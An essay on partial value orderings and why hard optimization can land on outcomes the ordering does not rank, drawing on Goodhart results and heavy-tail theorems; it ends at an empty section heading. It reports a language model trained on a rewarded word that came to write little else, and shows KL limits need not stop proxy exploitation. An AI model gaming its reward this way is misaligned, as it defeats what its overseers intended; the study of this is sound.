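# Why strong optimization gravitates toward outcomes on which a partial value ordering is silent

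## Partial value orderings and their completions

A partial value ordering is a ranking of outcomes that leaves some pairs unranked, meaning that neither outcome is better and they are not equally good. Economists and philosophers have studied such orderings since at least the 1950s, mostly as a puzzle about human choice. They also raise a difficulty for any optimizer (a person, institution or machine that searches for the option with the highest score), because such a search needs a complete ranking. Someone therefore has to decide how the unranked pairs compare. One argument is that the harder the optimizer searches, the more its result depends on those decisions.

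### The small-improvement test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells a well-known example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A woman could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and after careful thought she finds neither career better. Improving the legal career slightly, say with a small raise, tests whether the two are equally good. If they were, the raise would make the legal career better than the musical one. Raz thought such a small raise would not do this, so he concluded that the careers were not equally good.

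Let A be the legal career, A+ the same career with the raise, and B the clarinet. A is neither better nor worse than B, and A+ is better than A but not better than B. So A and B are not equally good, and since neither is better, they are unranked. Chang (2002) called this the Small-Improvement Argument in *The possibility of parity*. She used it, with careers in accounting and skydiving as her example, to argue for a fourth relation, "on a par", in addition to better, worse and equal.

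The test assumes that anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. Bales, Cohen and Handfield include this assumption in their definition of equality in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, where two things are equal in value when neither is better and both compare in the same way with every third thing. The raise produces a third option, A+, which is better than law but not better than the clarinet. The test also works when the stakes are low. In another of their examples, somebody has no preference between a picnic and bowling, then learns that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. The picnic is now slightly worse than it was at the old fare, but it doesn't follow that this person must go bowling.

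An unranked pair differs from a pair without a common unit of measurement, because one item can rank above another even when no unit can express by how much (Chang 2013, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*). A difference in the kind of value does not by itself leave a pair unranked either. Money and music differ in kind, yet a brilliant musical career is plainly better than a miserable legal one. Wang (2025) makes the general point in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that being unranked is a relation between options, not between the objectives behind them.

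Philosophers disagree about what explains such gaps. The two options may be incomparable, "better" may be vague in the way that "bald" is, or there may be a definite ranking that nobody knows. The formal treatment is the same in each case, but the explanations may have different implications for whether a choice between such options can be a mistake.

### A set of utility functions in place of one

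A utility function u assigns a number to every outcome, and higher numbers mean better outcomes. One function cannot represent a gap, because of any two numbers either one is larger or they are the same. Several functions together can. Call a utility function admissible if it is consistent with every verdict that the partial ordering does give, and write U for the set of admissible functions. The ordering then follows from U by a single rule:

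**x is at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.**

The other relations are defined from this one. The outcome x is better than y when every function in U assigns x at least as high a number as y and at least one assigns it a higher number. The two are equally good when every function assigns them the same number. The ordering is *silent* on x and y, rather than ranking them as equal, when one function in U puts x higher and another puts y higher.

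Each function in U rates an outcome as a whole. In the career example, one function might give income more weight than artistic satisfaction and another might do the reverse, but neither measures income or music alone. The ordering ranks some pairs in which each outcome is better in one respect. For example, it ranks the brilliant musical career above the miserable legal one, so a function that ranks the legal career higher because of its salary contradicts the ordering and is not in U.

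Does a suitable set U always exist? For choices that involve risk, economists have a fairly complete answer. The objects of choice here are lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave axioms for preferences over lotteries, and whoever satisfies them ranks lotteries by the expected value of one utility function: multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up. Completeness, the requirement that every pair of lotteries have a ranking, is among those axioms. The others are these:

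- Reflexivity: every lottery is at least as good as itself.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves their ranking as it was.
- Continuity: a ranking that holds all along a sequence of lotteries still holds at the limit.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a utility theory that doesn't require a complete ranking. Work in this line looked for a single utility function that preserves every comparison in the incomplete ranking. Such a function ranks every pair of options, so the gaps in the original ranking can't be recovered from it. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, removed this limitation. They dropped completeness but kept the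 other axioms, which gives a set of utility functions instead of one. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

*Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2014) restates the result for finitely many outcomes and credits it to Shapley and Baucells (1998) as well. In this version, a ranking satisfies the axioms if and only if some set U generates it by the rule. The ranking is complete exactly when U can be reduced to one function.

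The theorem does not determine U uniquely. Multiplying any function in U by ten, or adding a constant to it, leaves every comparison unchanged. A 7 from one function and a 7 from another therefore have no common meaning, which causes problems when someone adds them. Adding a weighted average of two members to U also changes no comparison, because whenever both members rank x at least as high as y, their average does too. Two functions can thus represent the same ordering as a much larger set.

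### Completions and the default

A *completion* is a complete ranking that keeps all of the partial ordering's comparisons and fills its gaps. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that at least one always exists (cited in Kaivanto 2016, *Ensemble Prospectism*). There are usually many, and the comparisons they all share are exactly those in the original partial ordering.

The career example is small enough to work through in full. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

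| Career | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A+ (law with the raise) | 9 | 4 |
| A (law) | 8 | 3 |
| B (clarinet) | 5 | 7 |

Both functions rank A+ (law with the raise) above A (law without it), so the ordering does too. It ranks no other pair. Law scores 8 and the clarinet 5 under u₁, but law scores 3 and the clarinet 7 under u₂. The raise adds one point to law under each function, which is too little to put law above the clarinet under u₂.

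An optimizer that uses only u₁ ranks the options A+, A, B and selects law with the raise. One that uses only u₂ ranks them B, A+, A and selects the clarinet. Both rankings preserve the partial ordering's only comparison, A+ above A, but they lead to different careers. Kaivanto counts three strict rankings that place A+ above A. The third, A+, B, A, results from adding the two columns, which gives totals of 13, 12 and 11.

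*Tie-breaking* means choosing one completion over another when the ordering gives no reason to prefer either. The name is slightly misleading, because the two careers are not equally good. If they were, the raise would make one better than the other, but the ordering still doesn't rank law and music after the raise.

Judging what an optimizer has achieved also requires comparing the result with the *default*, the outcome that would occur without the optimizer. Suppose the woman has already accepted the ordinary legal post and will take it up if no search happens, so A is the default. A+ is then an improvement under both functions. Choosing the clarinet instead raises u₂ from 3 to 7 but lowers u₁ from 8 to 5. An optimizer that maximizes u₂ will therefore move her to a life that is worse than the default under u₁, which is also admissible.

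### What a weighted sum guarantees

The usual way to build a completion is to give each function in U a weight and add. Suppose that U contains finitely many functions u₁, …, uₙ, pick weights w₁, …, wₙ that are all greater than zero, and let

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x).

Let x* be an available option with the highest W. Then no available option is better than x* according to the ordering. Suppose some available option y were better. Every function would then give y at least as high a number as x*, and at least one would give y a higher number. Since W is a weighted sum of these numbers and every weight is positive, W(y) would be greater than W(x*), which contradicts x* having the highest W. Economists call an option like x* *undominated*.

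Maximizing any function that respects every strict ranking in the partial ordering yields an undominated option. If some option y were better than the maximizer x*, the function would assign y a higher number, so x* would not be the maximizer. A sum with positive weights is one such function. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren 2012) traces the general principle to Aumann.

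A single member of U may not preserve the ordering's strict preferences, because the rule that defines U forbids its members to reverse these preferences but allows ties. For example, let G be a gamble on the careers in the table that leads to A+ with probability 3/4 and to B with probability 1/4, and compare it with A for certain. Under u₁, G has an expected utility of 3/4 × 9 + 1/4 × 5 = 8, the same as A. Under u₂, it has 3/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 7 = 4.75, against 3 for A. The ordering therefore ranks G above A. G weakly dominates A, meaning that at least one admissible function ranks G higher and none ranks A higher. An optimizer that uses only u₁ may well pick A anyway, because the two options tie. Any positive weight on u₂ is enough to rule A out.

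These ties do not depend on the particular numbers. Evren proves that if a compact set U (roughly, one that is closed and bounded) represents the ordering by the rule of Dubra and colleagues, at least one function in U must have such ties. The only exceptions are complete orderings and orderings with no strict preferences.

A weighted sum with positive weights never selects a dominated option, but some undominated options are not selected under any weights. Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) under the two functions. The third option is undominated, since each of the others scores lower than it under one function. But no weighted sum selects it, because if the weights add up to 1, it always scores 4 and at least one of the others scores 5 or more. If lotteries are available, an even gamble between the first two options has an expected score of 5 under both functions and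 so dominates the third. For a class of orderings that he characterizes, Evren shows that if every mixture of the available lotteries is also available, each undominated option maximizes some function in a suitable U.

The guarantee also leaves open which undominated option wins, which depends on the weights. In the career table, let w be the share of the total weight that goes to u₁. A+ wins when w is above 3/7, and B wins when it is below. The result under equal weights depends on the scale of each function, which the ordering does not fix, so equal weights are not a neutral choice. Multiplying the u₂ column by ten leaves the ordering unchanged, but the equally weighted sums become 49 for A+ and 75 for B, and the winner changes from law to the clarinet.

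Engineers routinely fill gaps like this. In Wang's account, a self-driving car's planning software typically scores each candidate path with a single cost function, a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use, and takes the path that scores best. Engineers set the weights through test scenarios, and according to Wang nobody claims that the result is a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear which risks. He contrasts this with work by Bertsimas and colleagues on allocating donor livers in the United States. They simulated hundreds of possible policies and recorded outcomes including deaths, regional differences in access and transport distance. They then identified the dominated policies and left the choice among the rest to the policy community. But once an allocation policy is in force, its parameters fix a complete ranking of the candidates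 for each liver that arrives. Other choice rules use the whole of U without first fixing weights.

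## The argument in three claims

The idea that harder optimization makes the gaps in an ordering matter more contains three separate claims:

1. If two completions have different unique optima, the ordering is silent between those optima.
2. The more powerful the optimizer, the more depends on which completion it maximizes.
3. With enough power, the result stops being a unanimous improvement, meaning an outcome that at least one admissible utility function ranks above the default and none ranks below it. The ordering then no longer supports the view that optimizing helped.

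Power here means the number or range of options the optimizer can search and bring about. Claim 1 follows from the definitions, so it holds however many options the optimizer compares. Claims 2 and 3 hold only for some sets of options, so anyone who relies on them has to show that they apply to the case in question.

### Different optima lie in a gap

Let x₁ be the single best available option under one completion and x₂ the single best under another. If the ordering ranked x₁ at least as good as x₂, the second completion would too, because a completion keeps all of the ordering's comparisons. But the second completion ranks x₂ strictly higher, because x₂ is its only optimum. By the same reasoning with the options swapped, the ordering doesn't rank x₂ at least as good as x₁ either, so it is silent on the pair. The proof also works for two admissible functions in place of two completions.

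The word "unique" excludes ties, such as the one under u₁ between the ordinary legal post and the gamble. Optimizers using u₁ and u₂ might choose differently between those two options even though the ordering ranks them.

Claim 1 identifies where completions can disagree, but does not imply that they will. Suppose the woman finds a part-time legal post that leaves her time to play professionally, and it scores 10 under u₁ and 8 under u₂. Both optimizers now choose it. The ordering still has a gap between full-time law and the clarinet, but the gap no longer affects either optimizer's choice. Here a wider search removed the disagreement, so optimizers have no special tendency toward gaps.

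### The share lost

Claims 2 and 3 need a measure of how much depends on the choice of completion. Counting points under some function v won't do, because multiplying v by ten leaves the ordering unchanged and makes every loss ten times as large. A better measure compares the loss with what v could have gained. Let d be the default, x_u the best available option under u, and x_v the best under v. When the optimizer maximizes u, the share lost for v is

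**L = 1 − [v(x_u) − v(d)] / [v(x_v) − v(d)].**

The numerator is the gain over the default, measured by v, that maximizing u produced. The denominator is the largest such gain available. L is 0 if maximizing u gives v its best possible value, 1 if it leaves v at its default value, and above 1 if it leaves v below its default value. L has no upper limit.

L does not depend on v's units. If v becomes av + b, where a is positive, b cancels in each difference and a cancels in the ratio.

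In the career example, the default is the ordinary legal post. Maximizing u₁ leads to law with the raise, which lifts u₂ from 3 to 4 when 7 is possible, so L for u₂ is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Maximizing u₂ leads to the clarinet, which lowers u₁ from 8 to 5 when 9 is possible, so L for u₁ is 1 − (−3)/1 = 4. The share lost can therefore depend greatly on which function the optimizer maximizes.

Claim 3 holds exactly when L exceeds 1 for some admissible v. Then v ranks the result below the default while u ranks it above, so the ordering ranks neither above the other. When L equals 1, the result and the default tie under v, and the ordering still ranks the result higher as long as no other admissible function ranks it lower. The formula doesn't cover functions for which the default is already the best available outcome, because the denominator is then zero. Under such a function, any change is at best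 neutral.

A high L doesn't necessarily mean a disaster. In the career example, L is as high as 4 partly because the best available gain under u₁ was one point, the value of a small raise.

### A worked illustration

A village council can approve any number of new homes up to r thousand, and the default is to build none. Let x be the number built, in thousands. The ordering has two admissible functions, with numbers chosen for illustration:

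u(x) = x and v(x) = x − 0.1x².

Growth is always good under u, but crowding gradually cancels its benefit under v, which rises to 2.5 at x = 5, returns to zero at x = 10 and then keeps falling.

For a smaller plan x and a larger plan y, u is always higher for y, and v(y) − v(x) = (y − x)(1 − 0.1(x + y)). The larger plan is therefore better whenever the two sizes add up to 10 or less. When they add up to more than 10, the ordering ranks neither plan above the other.

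| r | Best plan under u | Best plan under v | v at u's best plan | L for v | u's best plan against building nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | better |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.36 | better |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | better (v ties) |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | −20 | 9 | silent |

Both functions increase with the number of homes up to r = 5, so the council will build as much as possible whichever one it maximizes. Beyond that point the share lost is L = 1 − (r − 0.1r²)/2.5, which simplifies to ((r − 5)/5)². Between 5 and 10, the choice of function matters more as r grows, which is claim 2. Claim 3 becomes true only when r passes 10, because until then building r thousand homes is still better than building none.

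If the council maximizes v instead, it stops at 5. The share lost for u is then 1 − 5/r, which is 0.375 at r = 8 and 0.75 at r = 20. The share grows with r but never reaches 1. So claim 2 holds whichever function the council maximizes, but claim 3 holds only if it maximizes u.

A weighted sum of u and v does not reliably prevent this. With equal weights, the sum is 2x − 0.1x², which peaks at x = 10, where v returns to its default value. With nine times as much weight on u as on v, the sum peaks at x = 50. If the council can build that much, v falls to −200 and L is 81. Both sums have positive weights, so no dominated plan maximizes either one, but the plans that do maximize them differ by 40,000 homes.

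A small change to v makes claims 2 and 3 false. If crowding stopped getting worse after the first 5,000 homes, v would stay at 2.5 from there on. Maximizing u would then give v its best value at every r, and L would always be 0.

### Can a choice be wrong where the ordering is silent?

The council that builds 20,000 homes can reply that it has done nothing wrong, because the ordering doesn't rank its plan as worse than building 5,000 homes or building none. On one appealing view, as Tenenbaum (2024) puts it in *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, a person may rationally choose any option that isn't worse than another. If so, the silence that claims 1 and 3 describe just leaves people free to choose.

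The ordering's silence on an outcome doesn't establish that the optimizer did harm or that the outcome is acceptable, and the three claims don't establish harm either. Whether the outcome is permissible depends on why the ordering is silent.

John Broome examines that question in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022). He assumes that a person with two options may choose one of them if the other is not better. If two options are definitely unranked, choosing either is definitely permissible, and the council's reply succeeds. But Broome thinks these gaps are a form of vagueness. A vague word can be made precise in several ways, called sharpenings, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. Sharpenings of "better" work much like completions. Law is better than the clarinet on some of them and worse on others, so neither choice is definitely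 permissible.

The difference shows up when choices follow one another. Suppose the woman turns down law with the raise to play the clarinet, then the next day gives up the clarinet for law without the raise. The ordering doesn't rank the options in either pair, yet she ends up with a career worse than one she could have had. Every sharpening that puts the clarinet at least level with law plus the raise must put it above law without the raise. So on every sharpening at least one of her two choices was wrong, although there may be no answer as to which. Broome discusses the same pattern of choices using Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French.

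Chang disagrees in the same volume. She calls the loss "normative leakage" and regards it as an ordinary part of a rational life, because people need to be able to change direction even when they lose something by it. But she accepts that too much of it would undermine a person's rational agency.

An optimizer that uses one completion throughout can't lose value in this way, because a complete ranking that puts the clarinet above law with the raise also puts it above law without the raise. But a series of optimizers with different completions can lose value if, for example, the first maximizes u₂ and chooses the clarinet, and the second maximizes u₁ after the raise is gone and exchanges the clarinet for law without the raise. Even if each choice is permissible, together they leave her worse off than she needed to be.

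### Agreement in advance

*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) argues that Goodharting can be the best choice, not just a permitted one. "Goodharting" means optimizing a measure so hard that it stops tracking what people wanted it to track. In the paper's example, maximizing one function and ignoring another looks like Goodharting, but supporters of both functions would have agreed to it beforehand.

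A robot moves along a row with a left, a middle and a right square, and each turn it moves one square or stays put. One reward function, U_L, gives 1 for each turn on the left square, and another, U_R, gives 1 for each turn on the right. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to U_L being correct and 49.9% to U_R, and it can't learn any more. It maximizes expected reward by going left and staying there forever, where U_R gives no reward, even though the two probabilities differ by only 0.2 percentage points.

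Armstrong then considers an agent that cares only about U_R. This agent knows that the robot is unsure between U_R and one other function, that the two never give a reward at the same time, and that U_R is equally likely to be the more or the less probable of the two. The agent concludes that the robot should maximize whichever function turns out to be more probable, because that policy gives the agent an even chance of a reward every turn, which averages half a point per turn.

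If the robot splits its time between the two squares, it earns reward under U_R on fewer than half of its turns, because it has to cross the middle. Cycling through left, middle, right, middle earns that reward on one turn in four, and staying n turns at each end earns it on n turns out of every 2n + 2. The agent that cares about U_R objects to the robot's policy only after learning that U_L is more probable.

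The share lost for U_R, relative to a robot that stays in the middle, is 1 no matter how long the robot runs. The number of turns lost keeps growing, so claim 2 is true of turns but not of the share. Claim 3 is false because U_R is no lower than at the default.

Agreement in advance does not require a unanimous improvement, though. In another version, Armstrong adds a square worth 1.5 under U_L and −0.1 under U_R, and a second square with those values swapped. The robot goes to the first square. L for U_R is now about 1.07, so claim 3 is true. But the agent that cares about U_R would still have agreed in advance, because an even chance of 1.5 or −0.1 averages 0.7 per turn.

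Such agreement has a general limit. Under v, a fair coin toss between x_u and x_v yields on average 1 − L/2 times the best possible gain, which is positive only when L is below 2. In the village at r = 20, L is 9 and the toss averages −8.75 under v, so a resident who accepts v would rather build nothing than take part.

Even when L is low, a compromise can be better than the toss. At r = 8, tossing a coin between 8,000 and 5,000 homes averages 6.5 under u and 2.05 under v. Building 6,500 homes for certain gives the same 6.5 under u and a higher 2.275 under v. The robot's middle square is no such compromise, because it gives no reward under either function. Armstrong thinks people fear extreme outcomes partly because what they value has diminishing returns, but a reward of 1 for every turn has none.

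The agreement also depends on a fair draw. Armstrong doubts that real cases meet this condition, because a learning process that favours simple functions will tend to give a low probability to the complicated function people want. Tie-breaking has a similar problem. An engineer who picks weights because they are easy to measure or tune has not drawn a completion at random, so someone whose values are hard to measure had no reason to agree beforehand. In addition, the robot is unsure which function is correct, but in a real gap there may be no correct function, in which case the argument applies only if somebody actually draws lots.

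### Gaps that reflection may close

A person who finds neither of two options better today may come to prefer one later. Wang distinguishes picking an option, for example by tossing a coin, from resolving the choice. Resolving it means coming to prefer one option through deliberation, without learning anything new about either. Picking seems fine for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but it seems unfitting for Sartre's student, because in working out what to do he also decides what kind of person to be.

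Chang argues that arbitrary stipulation does not settle such questions. If it is vague whether a man is bald, people can agree to call him bald, and nothing is left to find out. But declaring investment banking a better career than interior design leaves open how the two compare. Chang thinks this is true even when little is at stake. A teacher who declares one child's finger painting more beautiful than another's, for no reason, hasn't settled which is more beautiful.

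On these views, maximizing a completion means acting on an answer that nobody has reached yet. How much harm this does depends on whether the action can be undone. Suppose the village builds 5,000 homes and later concludes that growth is always good. It can add the other 15,000 then, and under u it has lost only the benefit of having them sooner. If it builds 20,000 first and later concludes that v was right, it can't easily go back to 5,000, so it is left with −20 under v when it could have had 2.5.

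Optimization can also prevent reflection by hiding the need for it. Wang points out that an optimizer with a single score cannot identify unranked options. The people affected see a definite answer and may never learn that there was a question to think about. Wang also does not expect current AI agents to do this reflection, because no known technique lets them revise their objectives as people revise their desires.

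This reply has limits, because some gaps may never close, and then waiting gains nothing. Waiting may also be impossible or itself irreversible. The student, for example, can't put off his decision until the war is over. Wang notes that a self-driving car that passed every hard choice to its driver would defeat its purpose and could be dangerous.

### Permissible choices that still matter

Comparisons that feel impossible to make range from trivial to life-changing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions choosing between cereal and oatmeal for breakfast, and between studying law and philosophy. A rule that permits every option that isn't worse than another treats these choices alike, although people rightly take more care over what to study.

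Tenenbaum argues that a choice can require deliberation even when the person already knows that both options are permissible. His example is Mary, an academic who has advised many colleagues on whether to retire early and concluded each time that neither option was better. She now faces the same choice and has no reason to think her case is different. Chang argues in *Hard Choices* (2017) that people are often sure enough of such a conclusion that more thought would not be worthwhile. But Tenenbaum says it would be bizarre for Mary to retire or stay on that basis alone, without considering her own reasons.

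He explains this with a condition from Kant, that choosing rationally means making the right choice for the right reasons. Suppose Mary retires to move to Minnesota and live near her family. She has overlooked a new policy that would let her work from there, with the same time for her family and more money. Her reason for retiring therefore supports staying in the job. Retiring to write a novel might still have been a good choice. Mary knew from her colleagues' cases that there was some good way to retire early, but she didn't know that hers was one.

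The example also shows how a broad description can hide a dominated plan. "Retire" and "stay" may be unranked as general options even when one specific way of retiring is worse in every relevant respect than one specific way of staying. An optimizer that compares only the broad categories might choose the dominated plan, while one that compares outcomes in full detail would avoid it.

Some important choices don't call for long thought. Tenenbaum describes having time to save either a grandmother's portrait or a son's graduation yearbook from a fire, but not both. Both matter a great deal, but the reasons for each are clear, and a person can simply take one.

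Another of Tenenbaum's examples is closer to handing choices over to an optimizer. Jeri follows a planner's advice on where to live, whom to marry and what career to have. The planner reasons better than Jeri and always chooses well, but it explains very little. Tenenbaum thinks there is something seriously wrong with living like this, even though no single choice is a mistake. He is not sure he can argue conclusively for the Kantian condition without already assuming it. Someone who rejects the condition could accept the planner's choices, including those between options Jeri would have found unranked.

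## How searching more options amplifies disagreement

In the village example, the shape of two curves determined whether the choice of function mattered more as the council's power grew. Most optimizers search options that don't lie along a line, such as job applicants, candidate drugs or draft texts. In a simple statistical model of these cases, the optimizer draws N options at random and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger N means more optimization power. Best-of-n sampling from language models works this way. In this model, whether claims 2 and 3 hold depends mostly on how common very large disagreements between the admissible functions are.

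### The best of N options under normal distributions

Let u and v be two admissible functions, and split the score that each gives an option into two parts:

**u = s + p and v = s + q.**

Both functions share the part s, while p belongs only to u and q only to v. The three parts vary independently from one option to the next, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero. Let s have variance ρ and let p and q each have variance 1 − ρ. Then u and v both have a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between them. The default is an average option, scoring zero under both functions.

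Suppose the optimizer maximizes u and finds an option with a high score. Some of that score comes from s and some from p. The probability of a normal variable falls with its squared distance from the mean divided by its variance, so the most probable split is the one that minimizes s²/ρ + p²/(1 − ρ). The minimum is at s = ρu, and for normal distributions the most probable value is also the expected value. The search ignored q, which therefore still averages zero. So at the option that u selects,

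**expected v = ρ × u.**

With ρ = 0.9, the results for three sizes of search are as follows.

| N | Expected best score, under either function | v's expected loss when u selects | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.39 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.49 | 0.1 |

The loss is the expected v-score of v's best option minus that of u's best option. It nearly doubles as N rises from 100 to 1,000,000. But the expected best gain under v grows at the same rate, so the share lost (the expected loss divided by the expected best gain) stays at 1 − ρ. Claim 2 is therefore true only of the absolute loss, and even that grows slowly. Multiplying the number of options by a hundred adds little more than a tenth of a standard deviation to the loss.

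The effect in Claim 3 never appears. The expected score under v keeps rising with N, so v becomes less likely to rank the result below the default, even when u and v are only weakly correlated. At ρ = 0.2, the chance that v ranks the option that scores highest under u below the average option is about 30% for N = 100, 22% for N = 10,000 and 16% for N = 1,000,000.

A unanimous improvement is harder to achieve when the ordering has many admissible functions, because it fails if even one of them ranks the chosen option below the default. Suppose there are ten functions besides u, all built in the same way with ρ = 0.2. The chance that all ten rank u's choice above the default is roughly 9% at N = 100 and 28% at N = 1,000,000. So u's choice usually isn't a unanimous improvement, but searching more options makes one more likely.

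Disagreement grows among the best options. With ρ = 0.9 overall, the correlation between u and v is only about 0.54 among the top 1% of options by u, and about 0.36 among the top millionth. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a similar result for a goal and a noisy measure of it. When both the goal and the noise are normally distributed, the correlation among the top-scoring options goes to zero, but extremely slowly. The optimizer therefore ends up among options whose order under u only weakly predicts their order under v, and the partial ordering is silent on many pairs of these options. Yet v still rates nearly all of them well above average.

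### When a higher score is worse news

The model assumes that u and v disagree to the same extent about every kind of option. Neyman's *How much do you believe your results* uses medical trials to show what can happen when a similar assumption fails. A researcher tests 2,000 health interventions, and each result is the intervention's true quality plus random noise. If quality and noise are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an intervention's expected quality is half its result. This is the rule derived above, with quality as the shared part and noise as the private part.

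Neyman then supposes that half the trials have noise with a standard deviation of 3, and that the researcher can't tell which ones. A result of 2 could well come from a precise trial, but a result of 4 probably comes from a noisy one and deserves much less trust. Expected quality therefore falls over part of the range between 2 and 4. It rises again at higher results, where the researcher is almost certain that the trial was noisy, because expected quality is then about a tenth of the result and grows with it.

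In another version, the amount of noise has no upper limit. Expected quality peaks at 0.57, when the result is about 2.8, and is lower for all larger results. A larger result is mostly evidence that the trial was noisier than the researcher had thought.

The same can happen with two admissible functions. Suppose u and v nearly agree about familiar kinds of options but differ greatly about a few other kinds. An optimizer that searches for high values of u will find more and more options of those other kinds, because p can be very large only for those kinds.

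### Why extreme scores come from the heavier tail

The *tail* of a distribution describes how quickly the probability of exceeding x shrinks as x grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as it does for power laws. Normal distributions have light tails.

Suppose first that s and p are both normal with a standard deviation of 1. An option could reach a u score of 10 with about 5 from each part, or with 10 from one part and nothing from the other. The chance that both parts exceed 5 is about 8 in 100 trillion. The chance that one given part exceeds 10 is about ten billion times smaller. High scores therefore come from options that do well on both parts, and the shared part also raises v.

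Now let p have a heavy tail, so that it exceeds a large value x with probability 1/x³, and leave s unchanged. The chance that p alone exceeds 10 is 1 in 1,000. The chance that s and p both exceed 5 is about 2 in a billion, because s rarely exceeds 5. So an option with a score of 10 almost certainly has a large p and an ordinary s. Since v doesn't include p, the option is worth about as much under v as one picked at random.

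Cunningham (2024), in *Too Much Good News is Bad News*, gives a formula that covers both cases. It is a form of Tweedie's formula, which statisticians use to estimate a quantity from a noisy observation. If s is normal with variance σ², and f is the probability density of the u scores, then

**expected s = −σ² × (slope of log f at the observed score).**

When u is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the slope of log f is −u. Since σ² is ρ, the formula gives ρu again. When the upper tail of u is exponential, the slope is constant, so beyond some point a higher score no longer changes the expected s. When f falls like 1/u⁴, as in the heavy-tailed example, the slope is about −4/u and the expected s is about 4σ²/u. With σ² = 1, that is roughly 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.04 at a score of 100, so finding a higher score at this stage lowers the expected value under v.

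### The heavy-tail theorem

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, NeurIPS 2024) proves a general version. It models the proxy as the true goal plus an error, and optimization as accepting only options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold t. Picking the best of N options is similar when N is large, because the winning score rises with N.

To apply their theorem to two completions, let u take the place of the proxy and s the place of the goal, with p as the error. Using v itself as the goal would break one of the theorem's conditions. The error would then be u − v = p − q, which isn't independent of v because both contain q. With s as the goal, the conditions are:

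- s and p are independent.
- s has a finite average.
- p is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent draws of p is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it.
- The tail of s is lighter than the tail of p by more than a linear factor. Formally, for some power k greater than 1, tᵏ × P(s > t) / P(p > t) goes to zero as t grows.

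Under these conditions, the expected value of s among the accepted options returns to its ordinary average as t goes to infinity. If q is independent of both s and p, the expected value of v returns to its average too. Maximizing u then gives no higher expected v than picking an option at random.

The share lost therefore approaches 1, so claim 2 now holds for the share as well as in absolute terms. Claim 3 holds for some draws but not on average. If v's scores are symmetric around zero, u's choice scores below the default on v about half the time. With normal distributions, searching more options made this less likely.

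The condition about a linear factor matters when s and p both follow power laws and the tail of p is only slightly heavier. The chance that a score of m came mostly from s is then small and shrinks as m grows, but when it did, s is about m. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations show that if the two tail exponents differ by less than 1, the growth in s outweighs its falling probability, and the expected s grows without limit. Harder optimization then keeps raising the expected gain under v. But if q has the same tail as p, the best gain available under v grows faster, so the share lost still approaches 1.

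Kwa and colleagues also prove that if p has a light tail, one that falls faster than any exponential, and s has no upper limit and a finite average, then the expected s grows without limit as the threshold rises. The result is better still if s, the shared part, has a heavy tail. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *How much do you believe your results* points out that if the best intervention is ten standard deviations above the mean, normal noise has a negligible effect on estimates of its quality. Similarly, if the best options stand out mainly because of s, both functions select nearly the same ones and the share lost goes to zero.

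### How soon the effect appears

The theorem describes a limit, and a real search may stop long before reaching it. Kwa and colleagues simulated choosing the best of N options for values of N up to 65,536, with a goal that had twice the standard deviation of the error. Two functions that each added an independent error of this size to the same goal would have a correlation of 0.8. When the error was normal, the goal's value at the selected option rose steadily with N. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it usually rose at first and began to fall after a few hundred or a thousand options, though for one pair of distributions the peak came much later. With the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite average, optimization never helped noticeably.

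El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the case where the shared part is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the private part follows a power law. They find that selection can start to do harm once the selected fraction is about as small as the ratio of the private part's standard deviation to the shared part's. If u and v have a correlation of 0.98, this happens at roughly the top 14% of options. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.9999. But when the shared part also follows a power law, with a lighter tail, harm may not begin until the selected fraction is much smaller than this ratio. In one of their examples, the ratio is 1/256, but harm begins at around the top one in four million options.

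Optimization power can be measured by KL divergence as well as by the number of options. KL divergence, which researchers who train language models often use, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Kwa and colleagues prove that limiting it to keep the optimizer close to its default behaviour gives no protection if u is heavy-tailed and v is light-tailed. An optimizer can behave almost as before, but with a small probability c/t choose an option that scores above t under u. Its average u score then rises by at least about c, however large t is. As t grows, the KL divergence goes to zero, and so does any gain under v.

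This result does not require independence, but it shows only that such behaviour is possible, and training may not lead to it. Kwa and colleagues trained a small language model on a reward that represented true quality plus a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". The model first wrote normal text that used the word slightly more often, and later wrote little except "the". They note that other training settings, such as a cap on the reward, would prevent this.

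### Results worse than average

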